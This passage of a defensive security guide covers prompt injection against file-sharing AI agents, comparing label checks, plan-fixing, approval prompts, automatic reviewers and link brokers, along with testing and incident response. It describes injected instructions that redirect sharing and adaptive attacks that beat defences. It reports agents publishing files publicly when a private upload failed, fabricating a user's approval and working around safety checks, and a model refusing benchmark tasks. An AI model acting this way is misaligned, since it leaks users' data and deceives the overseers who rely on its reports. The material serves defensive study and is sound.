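Another approach is to limit the agent's tools before it starts. AgentDojo includes a defence in which the model first picks the tools its task needs and loses access to the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) found that, on the banking tasks with a DeepSeek model, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 87% to 25%. When Costa and colleagues tried the same defence with GPT-4o, 20 attacks succeeded. The defence can't help when the user's task requires the same tool the attacker wants to use.

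A less restrictive option is to make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any files or emails. If the user asks it to share contract 17 with the lawyer, the plan is to find the contract and then share it with the lawyer's account. A hidden instruction in the contract can't add a third step that shares the whole folder. But if the plan includes looking up the lawyer's address in an email, an attacker who wrote that email can still change the recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to restrict an email assistant only slightly, because the content of an email should rarely decide which actions it takes. The plan would be more restrictive if the user asked the assistant to deal with all the requests in their inbox, since the actions would then depend on what the emails say.

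### How CaMeL and FIDES check a request to create a link

Information-flow control labels data by its sensitivity and origin, and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues) and FIDES (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft), apply it to agents. Both develop Willison's idea of keeping the planning model away from untrusted text.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short program to carry out the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted text, for example to find a date in an email, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that this software tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the software checks these tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

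FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the text. It can also read the text itself, but then FIDES treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted.

Combining data also combines its labels. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one contract, and Ben, Chen and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. If either contract came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

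FIDES can make two checks before a tool sends data out:

- Trusted action: the agent decided to make the call, and chose its important details, using only trusted data.
- Permitted flow: everyone who will receive the data may already read it.

In later work on FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let a call that sends data proceed if it passes either check. Suppose that only the firm's staff may read contract 17. The checks would then treat four requests as follows:

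| Request to create a link | Trusted action? | Permitted flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 17 for the lawyer, whose address the user typed | Yes | No | Allowed |
| The whole folder for anyone, after the planning model read a hidden instruction | No | No | Blocked |
| Contract 17 for an address taken from the contract itself | No | No | Blocked |
| Contract 17 for a colleague, after the planning model read an outside email | No | Yes | Allowed |

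This rule can miss accidental leaks. Suppose the user asks for a link to open contract 17 on a phone, and the agent creates one that works for anyone. The call passes the first check because the agent had read nothing untrusted. A company should therefore require the second check for every open link. An open link's audience is everyone, so any private file would fail that check. Requiring both checks for every link would be too strict, since it would stop the user from sending the lawyer a contract that only staff may read.

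Links also pose a problem because the labels belong to pieces of text. The name "contracts folder" is not secret, so a check that looks only at the name's label could approve a link to the private files inside. The software has to look up who may read the files, and it should then give the new link the same label as the files. Otherwise, the agent could paste the link into a public comment.

Neither design stops every kind of manipulation. An injected instruction can still corrupt a summary that the agent has permission to send. With FIDES, an observer can also infer a little from the order of the agent's actions, much as Lampson's dishonest program could signal through the computer's speed. The checks also depend on accurate labels. If a payroll file's access list includes the whole company, an agent can share the file with everyone there.

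### What the label checks cost

With its checks on, FIDES stopped every real attack in the AgentDojo test, while 152 succeeded against the undefended agent. Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of the tasks, the agent that simply lost its powers after exposure completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES therefore recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost under the simpler defense.

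CaMeL's cost depends heavily on the model. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, obtained much better results with recent models. They divided the AgentDojo tools among several agents and ran CaMeL in each:

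| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91% | 84% |

The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52, perhaps because they resembled a security test. More importantly, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off the policies that check where data may go, so their results leave out some of the drawbacks of controlling links. Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its program before reading any data. If a file is missing, for instance, the program can look elsewhere only if the model included that step from the start.

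They also found that CaMeL can fail when agents work together. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Lampson's transitivity rule was meant to prevent this. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and hiding the data from the agent's planning model. Across five models, average attack success was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the fix. The fix reduced GPT-5.5's task completion rate further, from 73% to 66%.

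Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the label checks. The undefended agent in these tests acts without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore counted the approvals each design would need. Their new agent, PRUDENTIA, is a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. The results with GPT-5 were:

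| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72% | 35% | 52 |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 72% | 43% | 40 |
| FIDES | 79% | 57% | 41 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80% | 73% | 7 |

PRUDENTIA requires fewer approvals because the user vouches for data instead of for each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email contains a hidden instruction, approving it also lets the agent act on that instruction. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. A company should likewise require a separate decision for each link that gives someone new access.

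AgentDojo may understate how much all these defences reduce task completion. On the less predictable tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with every defence tested than with none. Token use also varies between defences. For agents that control a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, while a version of FIDES added 29.6 times as many because it sends the planning model the full history at every step.

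### What an approval prompt should show

Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks on AgentDojo partly because they assume that a person would review and stop harmful requests. For that to be realistic, the prompt has to contain what the person needs to judge the request. A prompt that says "Allow the assistant to share a file?" does not. A better one might read:

```
File:      contract-17.pdf (staff only)
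Audience:  counsel@new-firm.example (outside the company, first request)
Access:    view only, after login
Expires:   11 December 2026, 17:00
Cause:     the address came from contract-17.pdf, not from your message
```

The last line may be the most useful, because it shows the user that someone else chose the recipient. Software outside the model should fill in every line from the file's access list, the company's directory and the agent's recorded actions. If the agent writes them, a hijacked agent can describe the attacker as the firm's new lawyer. Kolluri and colleagues likewise recommend showing the labels and the data's origin, since an attacker can't alter the labels.

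Even a careful reader will miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could hide data in an email using invisible characters. They also note that approving actions by voice is much harder than on a desktop computer.

### How often people approve by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

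The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real employee would. A command is also harder to read than a well-designed sharing prompt. But the decline over a session suggests that even good prompts will stop working if people see too many. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. This may be because people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, or because plans need changing more often.

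Anthropic was testing auto mode, a replacement for these prompts in which another model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having them check those commands too would have added very little.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and injected text can't reach it directly. Administrators can list the company's trusted domains, storage buckets and code repositories, and the model treats everything else as external. In one case, an agent tried to share a script for debugging through a GitHub gist, and auto mode blocked it as exfiltration. In another, an upload to an internal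 drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, much as the agents in PixelLeak published screenshots.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and 52 cases is a small sample. An automatic reviewer that misses about one overreach in six is probably better than a person who has already clicked through 50 prompts, but it is not good enough to be the only protection for a payroll file.

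### Have a broker create the links

A broker is a separate service that creates links for the agent and applies the company's rules before it does so. It resembles Lampson's masking, because the agent no longer controls what goes into the channel. The agent itself has no permission to share. To send contract 17 to the lawyer, it fills in a short form:

```
file:       contract-17.pdf
recipient:  lawyer@partner.example
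access:     view
days:       7
```

The broker then works through these steps:

1. It looks up who may read the file, and checks whether the recipient is a colleague, a known partner or a stranger.
2. It checks whether the recipient's address appears in the user's own message. The chat application supplies that message directly, so the agent can't alter it.
3. It approves the request, refuses it, or sends it to a person.
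4. If the request succeeds, it gives the recipient's account access to the file and emails the recipient. The agent learns only that the file is on its way, and never holds the link.
5. It records the request, the decision and the expiry date.

The form should have a fixed set of fields, and the broker should reject anything else. *The Same Zero* describes a checking program that inspected ordinary tool calls instead. It looked for destinations in fields with names like "recipient" and "to", so it missed the email tool's fields, which were called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

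The firm might give its broker these rules:

- For a colleague who can already read the file, the broker sends the file's ordinary address. If the colleague can't read it, the file's owner decides.
- For a known partner, the broker shares a single file automatically if the file belongs to that partner's project and the user typed the address. Otherwise the user has to approve.
- For an unknown address, the user has to approve each file. The broker refuses to share a folder, whatever the user says.
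- For a public page, an employee responsible for publishing reads the content and posts it.

The table applies these rules to 100 requests. The volumes are invented, so a company should replace them with its own.

| Request | Number | Automatic | Needs a person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 70 | 66 | 4 | 0 |
| Known partner | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Unknown address | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
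| Public page | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 19 | 1 |

A person has to approve 19 requests, compared with 100 if the firm required approval for everything and 30 if it required approval for everything that leaves the company. The lower number depends on the firm recording which project each file belongs to. Without those records, the 14 partner requests that now go through automatically would also need approval, and the total would rise to 33.

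Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant ask to share the whole contracts folder with an attacker's address. The broker blocks the request, and no employee can override it. If the instruction asks for only contract 17, the user sees a prompt showing that the address came from the contract. The user may still approve the request out of habit, but the attacker then gets one contract instead of a thousand.

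The address check has the same weakness as Claude's fetch rule, because an address in pasted text counts as one the user typed. The broker could ignore pasted text if the chat application marks it, or accept only partner addresses that an employee has already registered. The broker also can't stop the agent from creating links without it, so the firm first has to remove any cloud credentials the agent could use to sign URLs.

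No one seems to have published measurements of how well link brokers work, but companies have tried similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer's prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review. The engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode became available. They now use auto mode for all coding work but return to manual approval for some work that affects other teams.

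### Compare the designs

| Design | What it blocks | What it lets through | What work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sharing after exposure | Links requested by hidden instructions | Accidents, unless reading private data also removes the power | Reading outside text and then sharing a file |
| Fixed plan | Extra steps added by an attacker | A changed recipient or file, if the plan takes it from untrusted text | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads |
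| CaMeL or FIDES with data checks | Links that break the label rules | Mistakes in the labels, and false text in permitted messages | Many tasks with older models, fewer with newer ones |
| Human approval | Whatever the reviewer notices | Most bad requests, once approving is a habit | Work while nobody is available |
| Automatic reviewer | Most dangerous actions | Actions it wrongly thinks the user wanted | Very little |
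| Broker | Open links, and folders for strangers | The wrong file for a permitted recipient, and links made without the broker | Unusual sharing, until someone approves it |

For the contracts assistant, the link broker is the best place to start. The firm can add it without changing the model, and most requests to share with colleagues go through without delay. The broker only checks links, so it can't catch private text that the assistant copies into a message. CaMeL or FIDES would add protection there, but the firm would have to rebuild the assistant around one of them. An automatic reviewer is easier to add and could check those messages in the meantime.

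## Test a deployment and respond to a leaked link

A broker can be misconfigured, and an agent may still hold a credential that lets it create links without the broker. To find such gaps, a company can give the agent realistic work and then check whether an outsider can open any of the files.

### Run the agent on planted documents

The test needs a copy of the deployment with the same model, instructions, tools, permissions and sharing settings, but with invented documents. Testing injected instructions on the real contracts folder could cause a real leak. For the contracts assistant, the procedure might be:

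1. Write 20 fake contracts and put a different random phrase in each, so that testers can tell which file a stray copy came from. Save a few as scanned images.
2. Record who can open each file, which share links exist, and which buckets and repositories are public.
3. Give the agent ordinary tasks, such as sending contract 17 to the lawyer. In some runs, make the private way of sharing fail and see whether the agent publishes the file instead, as in PixelLeak.
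4. Repeat the tasks with an injected instruction in one of the documents. It might ask for a link to the whole folder, access for a stranger's account, or a copy in a gist. Every outside address should belong to the testers.
5. After each run, compare the permissions and settings with the earlier record. Collect every web address from the agent's tool calls, messages and network traffic.
6. Open each address in a browser with no login, and again from an outside account that is on no access list. Try it once more after its expiry time.
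7. Restore the files and settings before the next run.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, builds its tests in a similar way. Each scenario in its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, combines a legitimate user task with a malicious one hidden in data the agent reads. In some scenarios, the malicious task is to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task separately, since an attack that rarely succeeds but takes every file may matter more than one that often sends a harmless email.

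Testers should search the collected text for "X-Amz-Signature" (Amazon), "X-Goog-Signature" (Google) and "sig=" (Azure), because comparing settings will not reveal signed URLs. They should count a leak whenever an outsider could open a planted file, even if the link never left the user's chat. They should also record how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

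An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes a case in which the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and met that requirement by quoting an approval the user had never written. Testers should therefore compare every recorded approval with the user's actual messages. Anthropic's browser tests use a program in the test environment to check whether each attack succeeded. Testers can do the equivalent for links by opening them.

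### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent leaks nothing in 300 runs. If its true leak rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

An agent that makes 10,000 shares a month could then leak about 100 times a month. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs are too few to show it. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs:

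| Clean runs | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Leaks in 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If one of the 300 runs leaks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the cause, the testers have to restart the count, since the earlier runs tested a different system.

Repeating the same task gives less information than the formula assumes. With its automatic reviewer on, Fable 5.1 resisted all the attacks in Anthropic's browser test, which made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Treating the 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the attack success rate. If the ten attempts in a scenario always have the same outcome, there are only 110 independent trials and the limit is 2.7%. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two.

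CAISI's results suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the task. When it made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so at least one task must have been much harder than average. A company will therefore learn more from 300 different tasks than from 30 runs of ten tasks. It should draw the ordinary tasks from real staff requests, in roughly the same proportions.

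Some failures are too rare for testing to find. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. A leak that occurs in 0.01% of runs would have only a 3% chance of appearing in a 300-run test.

### Why fixed tests understate the risk from attackers

The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. That is reasonable for accidental leaks, but an attacker looks for a request that makes the agent fail. A test with 300 known injections estimates how often those injections work, but an attacker who sees them fail will write a new one.

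Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable to a trained attacker than to a fixed set of attacks. With a fixed set from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success in coding tasks. Gray Swan then used an attacking program that it had trained on the 40 coding scenarios in the test. This program succeeded in 57% of its attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added detectors for injected instructions in tool results, its success rate fell to 13%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

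Anthropic warns that this attacker had unusual advantages, since real attackers seldom know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it. All the successful attacks were on requests answered by Opus 4.8, an older model, after a safety filter redirected about 64% of requests to it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. A company should therefore test the whole product, including any model that requests may be redirected to.

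Other researchers have found similar gaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable, so part of that gap comes from the choice of cases.

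CAISI avoided this problem in its 2025 tests by developing attacks on some tasks and trying them on others. The success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the best new one. The method is still sound, but the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now very old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

An attack can also fail because the attacker's software was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tried a program that improves its attacks by learning from the target's responses. The program never received a useful signal, so *RAISED* rightly does not count its failure as evidence of a strong defence.

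*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the best result for a defence. An AI attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers before the user received them, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were not independent, because the attacker learned from each round, so the usual 95% upper limit on the leak rate (3 divided by 15,000, or 0.02%) does not apply. A filter on answers would also miss a link that the agent sends through a tool.

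A company without expert attackers can reuse attacks that others have developed. In a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts, participants found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Attacks that have beaten robust models are therefore the most useful to test with.

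The company should also test the deployment on the assumption that the model has already failed. A tester takes the agent's tools and credentials and spends a day trying to create a link that an outsider can open. If the tester succeeds, an injected instruction might make the agent do the same, however well the model did in the other tests. If the document suite, storage rules and broker stop every attempt, the company depends much less on the model to resist such instructions. The company should repeat both kinds of test whenever the model, a connector or a sharing setting changes.

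### Signals to monitor

After launch, the company needs alerts for changes that expose files and for outsiders opening them.

| Signal | Where to look | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creates a repository or changes who can see it | "repo.create" and "repo.access" in the GitHub organisation's audit log | An open-source release |
| Someone creates or uses an open document link | "AnonymousLinkCreated" and "AnonymousLinkUsed" in Microsoft 365's audit log | Sharing with a client |
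| Someone changes a bucket's access rules | "PutBucketPolicy" and "PutBucketAcl" in CloudTrail | Routine administration |
| An unfamiliar network downloads a file with a signed URL | S3 access logs or CloudTrail data events | An employee working from home |

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* recommends webhooks, which send automatic messages to another program, for a company that mainly wants to know when an event occurs. A copy of GitHub's documentation hosted on DagsHub, a platform for data and code, lists "repo.access" as the entry for a change in a repository's visibility.

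The company has to turn on S3 logs before a leak, because it can't recover a record of earlier downloads. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy bucket can quickly generate thousands of entries. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that a company can control the cost by recording only the operations and buckets it cares about. The contracts firm could start with downloads from the bucket of scanned contracts.

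The query below searches S3's access logs for successful downloads with signed URLs from outside the office network. It adapts an example from AWS's *Identifying presigned requests*:

```
SELECT requester, remoteip, key, COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM contracts_access_log
WHERE authtype = 'QueryString'
  AND request_uri LIKE '%X-Amz-Expires=%'
  AND operation = 'REST.GET.OBJECT'
  AND httpstatus IN ('200', '206')
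  AND remoteip NOT LIKE '203.0.113.%'
GROUP BY requester, remoteip, key
```

The "requester" is the signer, so the result also shows whose permission to remove. The firm would also exclude its private cloud addresses. It can find the first download of a file from a new network by saving the results and comparing them each day. These logs can arrive hours late, so an urgent alert should use CloudTrail instead. AWS describes how to count CloudTrail's entries for successful presigned downloads, and that count can trigger an alarm.

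Some matches will be harmless, such as downloads from the S3 console. AWS suggests grouping requests by user agent, a label that identifies the program making the request. This helps identify routine traffic, but a thief can choose any label. The network address can also mislead, because it may belong to a shared proxy.

The firm can also plant a few fake contracts in the real folder. Nobody has a reason to open them, so a download from outside the firm would be a strong sign that someone is copying the whole folder. This method wouldn't detect someone who steals only one real contract.

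### Look in employees' personal accounts

These alerts would have missed most of PixelLeak, because GitHub keeps events from a user's account in that user's security log, separate from the organisation's audit log. The manufacturer's agent that published billing records also ran on the employee's laptop, so the company had no central record of what the agent did.

Glow recommends starting an audit with the people who commit code to the company's private repositories, including those who have left. The auditor then checks each person's public repositories, releases and gists. Releases need a separate check because a repository can look empty in its file list when its images are attached to a release. Images from the gitshot program are easier to find because they appear under the tag "_gitshot".

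An auditor can't see secret gists this way, so employees have to check their own. The company should explain the audit to employees beforehand and examine only what is public or what employees choose to show. It may be quicker to search the agents' saved sessions for commands that create a repository, gist or release. Those records also show which file the agent uploaded and why.

Scanners for leaked passwords usually search for text patterns, such as the first characters of an AWS key. A screenshot stores a visible key as pixels, so a text search won't find it. Text-recognition software can help, but it may miss small type and has to process recordings frame by frame. People should also check the images themselves. Glow found an average of about 43 images per affected organisation, which one person can look through in a few minutes.

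In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports Glow's advice that the security team should manage the settings that decide whether agents can work unattended. This would also help with later audits if the team has the agents' command histories sent to a central store. Developers would lose some freedom to let agents run overnight.

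### What to do when a link leaks

Someone should first open the link from outside to confirm the leak, and write down the time so that investigators don't mistake the visit for a thief's. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, also puts verification first, followed by preserving evidence, containment and notification duties. For a leaked link, the full order is:

1. Preserve the logs. Save the agent's session, the link's settings and the access records, and stop any automatic deletion of logs. Save a public repository's visitor counts too, since GitHub keeps them for only 14 days. This should take minutes. If someone is downloading files at that moment, close access at once and save the records afterwards. AWS suggests considering a separate account for CloudTrail's logs, which also makes it harder for someone who controls the agent's credentials to delete them.
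2. Close access. Turn off the share link or make the repository private, and pause the agent so that it can't create another link. Making a repository private preserves more evidence than deleting it. Then try the link again from outside.
3. Replace the signing key if there is no way to cancel the link by itself. Also replace any password or key that appears in the leaked files, including those that a person could read in a screenshot.
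4. Find the copies. Search engines, web archives, messages and other people's copies of a repository may still hold the data, and the Muse links showed that DNS archives can keep titles. Glow advises asking anyone who has a copy to delete it. Don't paste a working link into a search engine or a public scanning service, because that creates another copy.
5. Remove the cause. Delete the agent's saved instruction from every project and computer that has it. After an attack, remove the hostile document or email as well, and search other mailboxes for the same message.
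6. Decide whom to notify. This comes last because it depends on what the earlier steps find, but the legal deadline may already be running, so someone should start on it the first day.

For screenshots, the replacement instruction can tell agents to use GitHub's command-line attachment option. GitHub (2026) says uploading requires write access to the repository and works with either the token from an ordinary command-line login or a classic personal access token. Images can be up to 10 MB, and videos can be up to 10 MB on free plans or 100 MB on paid ones. The instruction should tell the agent to stop and ask when an upload fails, because otherwise an agent with a recording that is too large could go back to using a public repository. The company should then repeat the task that caused the leak, using planted documents.

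### What replacing a key breaks

If a firm has sent partners 400 working links signed with one Azure account key and one link leaks, replacing the key cancels all 400. The firm then has to create and send 399 new ones. Backup jobs that log in with the old key also fail until someone updates them. User delegation links keep working, because Azure signs them with a different key.

Azure gives each storage account two keys, so the administrator can move programs to the second key before replacing the first. AWS allows each user two permanent access keys, so the administrator can create a new key, switch the programs to it, and deactivate the old one. Deactivating the old key is better than deleting it immediately, because the administrator can reactivate it if a forgotten program stops working. With temporary credentials, revoking the sessions interrupts running jobs until they obtain new credentials.

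The administrator can sometimes close access immediately and replace the key later. An S3 presigned URL names one file, so moving the file to a new path usually makes the link useless without affecting other links. This doesn't work for a link that opens a whole storage account. Moving the file is also not enough if the attacker may have the key itself, since they could sign a link to the new path. In that case the firm should replace the key at once and accept the disruption.

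### The 72-hour rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its data protection authority, counted from when the company becomes aware of the breach, not from when the agent created the link. A company that confirms a leak at 10:00 on Tuesday has until 10:00 on Friday. It can report what it knows by then and add details later. A late report has to explain the delay.

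A company doesn't have to report a breach to the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it generally has to tell the affected people too. A company that handles personal data on a client's behalf has to tell the client about a breach without undue delay.

If complete access logs show that only the firm's own staff opened the link, the firm has a good argument that the risk is low. Without those logs, it can't show that nobody else downloaded the contracts, and it may have to notify people even if no outsider saw their data. The GDPR requires the firm to keep a record of every personal data breach, including those it decides not to report. Screenshots of an unreleased product may contain no personal data, so the GDPR might not apply, but the firm's agreements with its customers may still require it to tell those customers about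 the leak.
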